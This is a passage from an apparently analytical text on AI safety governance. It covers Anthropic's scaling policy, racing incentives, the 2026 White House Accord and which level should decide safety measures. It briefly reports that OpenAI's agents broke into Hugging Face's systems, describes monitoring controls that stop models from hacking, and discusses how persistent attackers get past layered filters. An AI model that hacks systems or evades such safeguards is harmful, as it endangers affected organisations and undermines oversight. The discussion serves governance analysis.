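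The table has no row for the case where several laboratories are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic rewrote its policy with this case in mind and does not promise to delay if it arises. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. But a customer cannot rely on a company to pause just because it is free to.

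The trigger is also hard to judge, and Anthropic admits that it has been difficult to define. Anthropic will treat a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In July, Anthropic added that the second condition is not met if automation merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, for example by keeping progress steady when its speed would otherwise have halved.

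Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case relies heavily on the risk that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors, must also approve it. The company must then explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the exception harder to use, but regulators and customers have no vote.

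The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic need not publish the new text before the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued four revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0. Most were small, and one strengthened outside checks by letting the Trust approve external reviewers. Even so, a hospital that relies on the policy should record the version and date in its inventory, and could ask for a contract that requires notice of changes.

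California can sue a laboratory that breaks its own safety framework, but Anthropic deals with its duties under SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The state may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, lists objections from the critic Nathan Calvin, who calls the compliance framework weaker and complains that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

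### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a bad result for all. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

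The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic has essentially replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He would still rather the company drop a commitment openly than break it silently. Critics can also fairly object that if the pledge was always meant to depend on rivals, Anthropic could have said so in the pledge from the start.

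Judging each company by the risk it adds to what others are already doing can also obscure the total risk. Suppose five laboratories each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully call its share small, but together they create a risk of about 5 per cent a year. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, although doing so would not itself reduce those risks.

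OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had similar conditions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do this only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase. It also promised to acknowledge the change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

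OpenAI's trigger is the easiest of these to check because outsiders can see whether a rival has released a model, though OpenAI still judges for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. Anthropic, by contrast, has to forecast who will soon have a model. Google DeepMind's condition is looser because it doesn't specify how many others must adopt the measures.

### Why waiting is costly

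A small game shows how competition weakens a promise. Laboratories A and B each have a model ready but need three more months to finish its safeguards. Each can wait or release now. The payoffs are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A earns 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A therefore releases regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both earn 2 when they could have earned 3 by both waiting, a problem known as the prisoner's dilemma.

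A conditional promise can solve this if it is binding and A can see B's decision in time to copy it. Suppose A has bound itself to copy B. B can then get 3 by waiting or 2 by releasing, so it waits. This is the best argument for promises like Anthropic's. But if A can break its promise, it will be tempted to release once B has committed itself to waiting, and B may foresee this.

A penalty for releasing early also changes the result if it is above 1 and certain to be imposed, because waiting is then the better choice for each laboratory, whatever the other does. If the authority catches only half the offenders, the penalty must be above 2. Cheaper or faster safeguards would help too, because the laboratory that waits would lose less.

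Repeated competition can sustain an agreement without a penalty. Suppose each laboratory waits if the other has always waited, but releases early in every round after a breach. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile if the chance of another similar round is above one half. But a laboratory that expects its next model to give it a lasting lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

Customers and courts may already punish unsafe releases. If they reduce the gain from releasing alone from 4 to 2.5, A prefers to wait when B waits but still prefers to release when B releases. A should wait only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. Reliable information about a rival's safety work could then be enough to make both wait. Evaluators placed inside laboratories might provide some of that information.

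### Drift towards the safety limit

In this game, each laboratory makes one deliberate choice. Rasmussen's study of industrial accidents, discussed earlier for its hierarchy of control, also described a slower process, in which people's behaviour at work shifts within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push people away from economic failure, and people avoid overwork because they want to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the limit of safe performance.

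Work can become unsafe without anyone deciding that it should, because people try small shortcuts every day and keep those that save time and cause no visible harm. While other safeguards remain, the loss of one may have no immediate effect, so people do not notice how close they are to the limit of safe operation. Rasmussen saw this pattern in disasters such as the sinking of a ferry at Zeebrugge and the Chernobyl explosion. The error just before an accident may therefore be one that people had made many times without harm.

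Anthropic's records contain a possible example of workload pressure. Its first policy required dangerous-capability tests every three months. In October 2024 the company doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one made teams prioritize frequent testing over better methods. Anthropic (2026) also records on its updates page that its latest round of tests had been three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

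The longer interval may well have produced better tests, so this is weak evidence of drift. But each step of a drift would also look reasonable, and an outsider who sees only the latest policy would miss it. Comparing each version with the first is more informative. The comparison should include goals the company meets. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic completed an internal attack-testing goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

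Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could hold back these pressures for long, because a campaign works only while managers keep up the effort. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to recognise it. For a laboratory, a visible boundary would mean measurable limits, which Stelling and colleagues found almost entirely missing from safety frameworks.

### Proposals to slow down in September 2026

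These questions became public arguments in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the dangers of more capable AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing down together. Amodei (2026) summarises its three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: laboratories would admit independent evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

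Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to companies promising to be responsible only if others are. "There should be no qualifier on that," he said, according to Zee News, though he welcomed coordination to gain time. OpenAI's April 2025 clause on rivals' releases was such a qualifier, so anyone relying on his statement should check whether the company's current framework still contains one.

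Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought companies could pace themselves without new laws. He argued that the market rewards products that work and that a company should not release a product it lacks confidence in. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg added that laboratories face liability for harm and that users will avoid agents that don't follow their instructions. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking rivals to do the same.

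In the game's terms, Huang and Zuckerberg believe that the market already rewards companies for waiting. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that sends the wrong refund. The argument is less convincing for a model that helps a stranger attack a hospital, because the customer may be satisfied and the victim may never trace the harm to the laboratory. Meta's delay shows that a company will sometimes wait alone, but it doesn't show that a company would do so when a delay threatened its position.

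Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also considering a shared standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is private, but American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government commission supervises it. An AI standards body without similar legal backing could not stop a laboratory from leaving over a result it disliked.

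Elon Musk suggested that laboratories, including several in China, test one another's models. Rivals would have the expertise, but they would also gain from delaying a competitor.

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, welcomed a slowdown but objected to an industry-run body, because companies that profit from AI should not decide alone how much risk society accepts. She also asked whether American competition law would allow large companies to restrict production together. She argued that a government call for the slowdown would dispel the suspicion that the companies were serving themselves, although the government would need far more expertise to check their models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find.

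In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they include mandatory risk assessments and independent testing, and would let regulators block both commercial releases and internal training. Such a power would act like the penalty in the game, because no laboratory could gain by ignoring it. Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard to block a model. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly choices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to firms based in China.

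In November, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

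- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The commitments are firmer than Anthropic's appendix in one respect, because they do not depend on what rivals do. But they cover procedures and leave the level of safety to each company. None of the four layers requires a company to hold a model back until it has fixed a problem. The signatories are to meet regularly to develop standards, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the Accord with either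 a demanding or a lenient auditor.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It leaves open the possibility of later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, considered it largely a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered.

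The Federal Trade Commission can provide some indirect enforcement by acting against companies that deceive customers about their practices. However, the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, called for a review of earlier commission cases that might burden AI innovation. A large customer, such as a bank, can enforce a promise more directly if its contract requires the supplier to keep the four layers in place and share the auditor's conclusions.

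### Competition between governments

Governments can impose the penalties that would make waiting worthwhile, but they also compete with one another. A government that makes its laboratories wait may fear that laboratories abroad will overtake them. The payoff table then applies to two countries, with no authority above them to punish an early release.

American policy has treated AI as a race. In the foreword to the 2025 Action Plan, which Chiang reproduces, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. On his first day back in office he had revoked President Biden's order on AI, which placed requirements on developers. His June 2026 order brought back government review of advanced models before release, but only as a voluntary scheme (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic welcomed the order as a step towards "strengthening America's leadership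 in AI" (Fortune, 2026). The Accord followed in September. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Crowell & Moring interprets it as a move towards lighter regulation than the June order.

The race with China is probably only part of the explanation, since an administration that dislikes regulation might have chosen voluntary measures anyway. But the argument about the race also influences people who want stricter rules. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He favours slowing down while export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. If the controls preserve an American lead, American laboratories can use some of that lead to work on safety.

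How long American laboratories can delay without being overtaken depends on the size of their lead. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, and that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. A six-week delay across all American laboratories would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. The fear of being overtaken is therefore a weak argument against one short delay, but a stronger one against repeated delays. With two such delays a year, the lead would disappear in roughly two to four years if Chinese laboratories never slowed down and nothing else changed.

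Some safety measures help a country stay ahead. Anthropic's delay was partly to protect its model weights from theft, and a stolen model could quickly erase a lead. Competition between governments therefore gives them more reason to demand strong security from laboratories than to demand slow, costly tests for harms that would fall mainly on people elsewhere.

In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn of accidents sooner, but neither could safely agree to make its laboratories wait without a way to check that the other's were waiting too.

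## Choosing which level should decide a measure

Competition can lead a laboratory or a government to decide badly about a measure that mainly protects other people. Someone else might decide better, but who should decide depends on the measure. Six questions help identify the right decision-maker.

| Question | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Who has the information? | That level should choose the method, or share what it knows |
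| Who can act most cheaply? | That level should do the work |
| Who bears the harm? | If the decision-maker does not, someone acting for the victims should set a minimum |
| How far does the harm spill over? | The level that sets the minimum should answer to everyone within reach |
| Can people undo the harm? | If they cannot, the check has to come before the action |
| How fast must someone decide? | A level that cannot act in time should set rules in advance |

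### Subsidiarity and the cheapest cost avoider

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision should stay at the lowest level that can make it well. The Treaty on European Union applies it to powers that the Union shares with its member states. The Union may act only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union could do better because of the scale or effects of the action. Anyone who wants to move a decision upwards therefore has to give a reason.

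Under this principle, the hospital would decide which wards use its note-summarising assistant unless somebody could show that its choice affects people elsewhere. "Lowest" is best read here as closest to the people the decision will affect, since neither the laboratory nor the hospital is in charge of the other.

The other principle extends the least-cost rule for liability to deciding who does the work. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that could avoid accidents most cheaply the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose the assistant sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. The laboratory could correct the model for €2 million, or each hospital could add a software check for €5,000. The checks would cost €5 million across 1,000 hospitals, making the laboratory the cheaper avoider, but only €500,000 across 100 hospitals. The two options cost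 the same at 400 hospitals, so an assignment that made sense when the product was new may stop making sense as more hospitals adopt it.

The comparison assumes that both corrections work equally well, and it does not determine how much safety is enough. A laboratory may be able to correct a fault at the lowest cost but have little reason to correct it properly, so the party that corrects the fault need not also set the standard.

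### When the answers conflict

Under subsidiarity, the hospital may be the right level to decide a measure even when the laboratory could carry it out at lower cost. Many such conflicts disappear once the measure is split into parts: setting a minimum result, choosing the method, doing the work and checking it. For example, a health regulator could set the highest acceptable rate of wrong doses, the laboratory could correct the model, and the hospital could test the model's drafts.

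If a conflict remains, it makes sense to consider first whether the harm is irreversible and how far it spreads. When a harm is permanent and falls on outsiders, a public authority should set the minimum even if it knows less than the firms. The work can then go to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, and the choice of method to whoever has the best information. The harm comes first because people can correct a poor assignment after a reversible mistake, but may not get the chance after an irreversible one.

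This rule is weak because, with some imagination, almost any harm can look permanent and widespread, which would move every decision to the government. Anyone who proposes moving a decision there should have to explain, step by step, how a failed measure would lead to the harm, and agree to a date for reviewing the assignment.

The level that is in theory best suited to decide a measure sometimes lacks the capacity to do so. A small clinic without its own software tester, for example, could share one with other clinics before anyone takes the decision away from it.

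### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, including loss of privacy, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can change their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

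The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far a group should lead efforts against a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). For each risk they knew about, experts rated seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, received 4 or 5 for most risks. Deployers' ratings were moderate to high for many risks. The paper is less consistent about users. Their ratings are moderate or lower in the results section, but the discussion section groups them with deployers. People who are affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly received 2 or 3.

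The ratings for exposure to harm were almost the reverse. Users and affected people received 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, developers usually 3 or 4, and providers of computing and data mostly 2. Saeri and colleagues point out that such a mismatch is normal. Airline passengers, for example, do not maintain the aircraft. But in aviation and medicine, compulsory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible firms a reason to protect the people exposed. The researchers consider the equivalents for AI new or missing.

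The mismatch is a better argument for letting somebody who acts for patients set the minimum than for handing decisions to the patients themselves, who are the most exposed but cannot retrain a model.

These ratings alone can't determine which level should decide a measure. Experts gave a single score for overall responsibility, so a 5 could mean that developers cause a risk, that they are able to reduce it, or that they ought to. They also scored risks rather than measures, and one risk may call for a dozen measures. One expert with experience at a deployer rated deployers primarily responsible for privacy, because they choose the suppliers, decide how long to keep logs and control who has access. Those reasons are convincing for measures on suppliers, logs and access, but they don't cover a model that has memorised personal data in training.

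The panel was also unrepresentative. Of the 227 experts whose type of organisation is recorded, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at companies developing the most advanced AI. About 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The researchers state that the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation, but the bank is likely to be a deployer, and the study places most responsibility on others.

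Experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings of extreme vulnerability, but on only 14 per cent of the moderate ones. The researchers attribute disagreement about responsibility mainly to differences in values, such as how much blame belongs to a distant cause, and more data would not resolve those differences. They also did not ask which measures work. The study is therefore good evidence that many specialists expect developers and governments to lead, but weak evidence about who should decide any particular measure.

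### Three assignments

The six questions give different results for three measures: a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an AI agent's permissions in a hospital, and a shared format for incident reports.

| | Biological testing before release | Hospital agent's permissions | Format for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Laboratory on the model, government specialists on the threat | Hospital and its software supplier | Spread across all levels |
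| Cheapest to act | Laboratory, once for all customers | Hospital, with settings the supplier builds | One body, for everybody |
| Who bears the harm | The public | Patients | People whom the same fault harms later |
| Spillover | Worldwide | Mostly within the hospital | Everyone who could learn from a report |
| Can people undo it? | No | Depends on the action | Yes, at some cost |
| Time available | Weeks before release | Hours, if something goes wrong | Months |
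| Who should decide | Authority sets the pass mark, laboratory tests | Hospital, above a regulator's minimum | Authority, using a draft from developers and deployers |

In a biological test, specialists ask the model for help with the steps of making a dangerous pathogen and judge how much its answers add to what people could find elsewhere. The laboratory should run the test, because it has the model first and one set of tests covers every customer. But it should not set the pass mark alone, because an epidemic would mostly harm people outside the company and a rival's release could tempt the laboratory to lower the mark. Deployers can add little. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, measures by deployers or users would come too late or be too small in scale.

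A public authority should therefore set the pass mark and repeat a sample of the tests. Its specialists may know things about weapons programmes that they cannot share with a company. Where an authority has no power to demand access, as in Britain, the laboratory could publish its pass mark before testing and let an outside evaluator repeat some of the tests. This arrangement is weaker because the laboratory can still change the mark for its next model.

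In the second case, the hospital's assistant becomes an agent that can also book appointments, order blood tests and change prescriptions. The hospital knows which wards are short of staff and which drugs its doctors confuse. If 200 hospitals each changed their agent's permissions ten times a year, a regulator that had to approve every change would face 2,000 decisions a year, or eight every working day. It would probably approve most of them without looking closely.

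The hospital saves staff time by giving the agent more freedom, but patients bear much of the risk. The regulator can address this by setting minimum safeguards for the actions that are hardest to reverse. Staff can correct a wrong appointment with a phone call, but a patient may swallow a wrong dose within the hour. The regulator could therefore require a clinician to approve every change of prescription and let the hospital decide about appointments. The minimum safeguards should also cover reading notes, even though it looks harmless, because nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis.

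Choosing a format for incident reports is mainly a coordination problem. If 50 hospitals each use their own format and ten suppliers need to read the reports, somebody may have to make 500 translations. With a shared format, each of the 60 organisations adapts its records once. No hospital gains enough from this to organise it for the others. A large laboratory could impose a format on its customers, but it might leave out embarrassing details, such as whether it already knew about the fault. An authority can choose the format without writing it, and start with a few fields and add more later. Subsidiarity still matters, because hospital staff have to fill in the form and know which questions they can answer at the end of a shift.

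### How safeguards at two levels add up

Two levels often share a task, and their safeguards then work in sequence. Suppose a laboratory's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and a deployer's filter stops three of the remaining five, so two get through. If the deployer drops its filter because it trusts the laboratory, five get through.

The deployer could easily make this mistake. Its filter stops only three requests in every 100, so a manager who looks at that figure may see little reason to pay for it. It is better to compare those three with the five that would have passed without the filter.

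Filters are less effective against persistent attackers. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing, someone who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 5 per cent per attempt, that chance rises to 92 per cent. Closing an account after several blocked requests may therefore help more than slightly improving the filter, and only the level that controls the accounts can do this.

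The calculation also assumes that the deployer's filter stops 60 per cent of the requests that have already got past the laboratory's safeguards, and these are likely to be the hardest to stop. If the deployer built its filter on the laboratory's own model, four of the five remaining requests in every hundred might use a trick that gets past both. The filter would then stop none of those four and 60 per cent of the fifth, so it would only reduce the share of harmful requests that pass from 5 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

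Shared components cause layers to fail together in other ways too. Two filters may have been trained on the same examples, or run on the same cloud service and stop during the same outage. One of Saeri and colleagues' experts said that many developers of specialised systems simply switch on the bias detection in Microsoft's Azure platform and trust it. Any bias it misses can then go undetected in all their products. A deployer can find out how much protection its layer adds by testing it only on requests that have got past the laboratory's safeguards, and by asking its suppliers which components they share.

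The same problem can affect organisations. Saeri and colleagues see shared responsibility as a possible strength, because each group can add a layer of defence, but they warn that it can also become an "accountability sink" in which nobody is responsible. Developers and governments, the two groups with the highest ratings, could weaken together if competition leads developers to cut back on safety and press governments for lighter rules. An inventory that names a decision-maker for each layer makes an accountability sink less likely, but it does not make the layers independent.

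### Requiring firms to write and follow their own plans

A regulator may know that deployers need a second layer but not what that layer should be in each hospital or bank. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines rules designed for this situation. These management-based rules require a firm to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and, usually, follow it. The paper distinguishes them from two other types by the stage of a firm's work at which each intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe what a firm does, such as using a particular filter, and performance-based rules prescribe results, such as no more than one wrong dose per 100,000 letters.

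American meat processing shows how this works. Government inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal most bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to list the hazards at every stage, find the points where it could control them, set a limit for each point and decide what to do when a reading exceeds the limit. The plant must also keep records and check whether its plan works. The plan does not need advance approval, but inspectors can examine it and the records and take their own samples.

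Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based rules is strongest when firms differ greatly or their technology changes quickly, and when the regulator cannot easily measure results. If firms are alike, the regulator can prescribe a technology. If it can easily measure results, it can set a target and let the firms choose the method. AI safety often meets both conditions for management-based rules, since a bank and a hospital use the same model differently and nobody can easily count the disasters that a safeguard prevented.

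Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They consider fixed barriers, like guardrails on a road, unrealistic for this technology. They compare their approach to a leash, which lets a dog explore but works only while somebody holds it, and they say the approach likewise needs human oversight. California's SB 53 takes this approach by requiring safety frameworks.

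Requiring a plan is not always enough. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm compares the cost of planning with the gain it expects from carrying out the plan. Once it knows the actual gain or loss, it decides whether to carry the plan out. Suppose a study of the hospital assistant's failures would cost the software company €50,000, with a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement worth €300,000 to the company. The expected gain is €30,000, so the company will do the study only if it faces an expected penalty of more than €20,000 for having no plan. If the study finds the profitable improvement, the company will adopt it without being ordered to.

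The study might instead reveal a change that costs the company €400,000 and benefits only patients. The company will then not carry out the plan unless it expects to lose more than €400,000 by ignoring it. But a penalty that large gives the company a reason not to look hard for changes it would then have to make. The regulator therefore has to judge the quality of the study as well as whether the company followed it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals takes the lighter approach, requiring firms to plan reductions but not to make them, in the hope that they will find savings.

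Some evidence suggests that planning rules work. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared changes at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 American states that adopted such rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the rest in states that did not. Plants under the rules reduced their total toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which examines state programmes and a 1990 federal law, also finds strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution.

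However, plants report their own releases, and a Brandeis working paper with the same main title warns that reported releases can rise or fall depending on how well regulators can verify them. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies are unlikely to have benefits large or reliable enough to become the main form of environmental protection.

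The evidence applies only partly to AI. Bennear could add up pounds of chemicals, but no comparable record exists of the harm AI systems cause, so nobody can yet repeat her study for safety frameworks. A factory also saves money by wasting less of the chemicals it bought, whereas a laboratory may save nothing by preventing misuse. Planning rules therefore seem best suited to measures that differ between deployers and can be corrected after a mistake, such as the hospital agent's power to book appointments. For biological testing, a plan without a pass mark set by outsiders would leave too much to the laboratory.

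### Many centres or one authority

An arrangement is polycentric when every firm writes its own plan and several authorities supervise them. The alternative is to give one central authority the final say. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects many overlapping institutions at the international level and sees advantages in this. Different bodies can work on scientific knowledge, standards and military uses at the same time. Each can choose its own members, and a small group of countries can start without waiting for a treaty. But such a system may leave gaps or contain contradictory rules, and countries that dislike one body can turn to another.

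Adaptation to climate change provides a rough test of local decision-making, since much of it began locally without central direction. Biesbroek and Lesnikowski, in *Adaptation*, describe some successes. Rotterdam experimented with public squares that store water during heavy rain, and the idea spread. But results elsewhere were very uneven. An assessment of more than 400 cities with over a million inhabitants found that 81 per cent showed no sign of developing or carrying out adaptation measures. In Finland, Italy and Sweden, local work that the central government had not required tended to lack the money and staff to last. Smaller cities often could not make up the difference from their own taxes, as larger ones could.

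Some governments have given lower levels responsibilities without the resources or powers to meet them. Subsidiarity requires that the lower level can do the job well, so these transfers don't qualify, though they can look like it. A health ministry would make the same mistake if it told every clinic to supervise its own AI but provided neither staff nor test results.

Supporters of polycentric governance argue that several decision-making centres can try different solutions, and that the others still function when one fails. Biesbroek and Lesnikowski found few studies that demonstrate these benefits for adaptation. One exception is a comparison of water management systems, in which those with several centres and strong coordination performed better. This supports having many centres under common rules, but gives little reason to expect them to coordinate by themselves. The evidence also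 comes from a field where most experiments have only local effects. Flooding in one of Rotterdam's squares doesn't affect Hamburg, but if a laboratory publishes a dangerous model's weights, every country is exposed to the risk.

A central authority avoids contradictory rules and can act for people whom no firm or city represents. But its mistakes affect everyone at once, and it may know little about a particular ward or bank. For AI, it seems better for a central authority to set minimum standards against harm that is both permanent and widespread, and for many separate bodies to decide the rest. The central authority would also have to pay for some of the capacity that smaller deployers lack.

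### The American dispute over state laws

People who argue about the right level also have interests in the outcome. Adger and colleagues give the example of Pacific salmon fisheries, where some organisations emphasise cross-border problems and others choose to ignore them. The dispute over American AI law is similar. It concerns pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

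In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 sets of rules and that differing state laws would help China. Forty state attorneys general objected that Congress was offering no protections to replace the ones it would suspend. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since an order cannot override those laws by itself.

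Both sides of the moratorium debate had serious arguments about which level should decide. A laboratory trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in California affects users in Texas who never voted for it. But Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and moving a decision to a level that does not act amounts to deciding against the measure. Companies that wanted fewer rules had a reason to prefer the level that had made fewer, and state officials had an interest in keeping their powers. Some politicians who usually defend states' rights supported the moratorium, which suggests that they cared more about the content of the rules than about which level made them.

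One way to tell whether people favour a level itself or only its policy is to ask whether they would still favour it if the policy were the opposite. A company that wants a single national rule but would not accept California's as that rule is mainly asking for a weaker one. The same test applies to state officials who would welcome pre-emption by a stricter Congress.

Applying the six questions suggests that no single answer fits all state AI laws. Biological testing has consequences far beyond any state, so a federal minimum makes sense. A ban on AI therapy chatbots, such as the one in Illinois, mainly affects people in that state, and other states can watch how it works. When a federal law pre-empts state laws, it can set a floor that states may add to, as American law does for much industrial air pollution, or a ceiling that they may not exceed. A floor gives companies less uniform rules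 than a ceiling, but a ceiling makes everyone depend on Congress to set the right level and keep it up to date. The case for a ceiling is therefore weakest while the federal rule is new or lenient.

### Judging the result

Adger and colleagues offer four criteria for judging whether an adaptation to climate change has succeeded, and these work equally well for judging which level should decide a safety measure. Effectiveness is whether a measure achieves its aim. Efficiency compares its benefits with its costs, including those without a market price. Equity is about who gains and who loses. Legitimacy is how acceptable the decision is to the people it affects, whether or not they took part in making it.

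Suppose a ministry is deciding who should set the permissions of AI agents in 20 large hospitals and 80 small ones. If each hospital decides, each large one has one serious error a year and each small one has five, because it has less expertise. If the ministry sets the same permissions for all, every hospital has three. The ministry could also set a minimum and let large hospitals use their own, safer settings. Each hospital that makes its own settings spends €30,000 a year on them, and the ministry spends €1 million. These figures are invented.

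| Who sets the permissions | Serious errors a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | 420 | €3.0 million |
| The ministry, for all | 300 | €1.0 million |
| The ministry sets a minimum, large hospitals go further | 260 | €1.6 million |

The third option is the most effective. It prevents 40 more errors than the second for another €600,000, or €15,000 per error, which most people would probably consider efficient. Equity is harder to judge. The ministry's uniform settings would triple the errors at large hospitals to help patients at small ones. The third option avoids this but still leaves small hospitals with three times as many errors as large ones. The ministry could spend the next €600,000 on experts for the small hospitals instead.

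The table cannot show legitimacy. Patients might reject the safest option if nobody told them that an agent was reading their notes, and doctors who had no part in choosing the settings may work around them. Adger and colleagues note that decisions without legitimacy are less likely to be fully implemented, so a lack of legitimacy can eventually make a measure less effective too.

People also give the criteria different weights. A software company may care most about efficiency and a patients' group about equity. Adger and colleagues point out that an agency may ignore an effect because it counts as "somebody else's problem". Their example is a flood embankment that protects one place and increases the danger downstream. Similarly, a hospital that blocks a criminal's AI-written emails may send the criminal to a nearby clinic, which would look like a success if the evaluation counted only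 the hospital's own losses.

The longer a decision will last, the more work should go into it. A farmer has to think about next year's drought when choosing next year's crop, but decades ahead when buying an irrigation system. The hospital can review its agent's permissions whenever the model changes. A national format for incident reports may last ten years, because thousands of organisations will build their software around it, so it should have a longer trial before it becomes compulsory.

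## Passing warnings from one level to another

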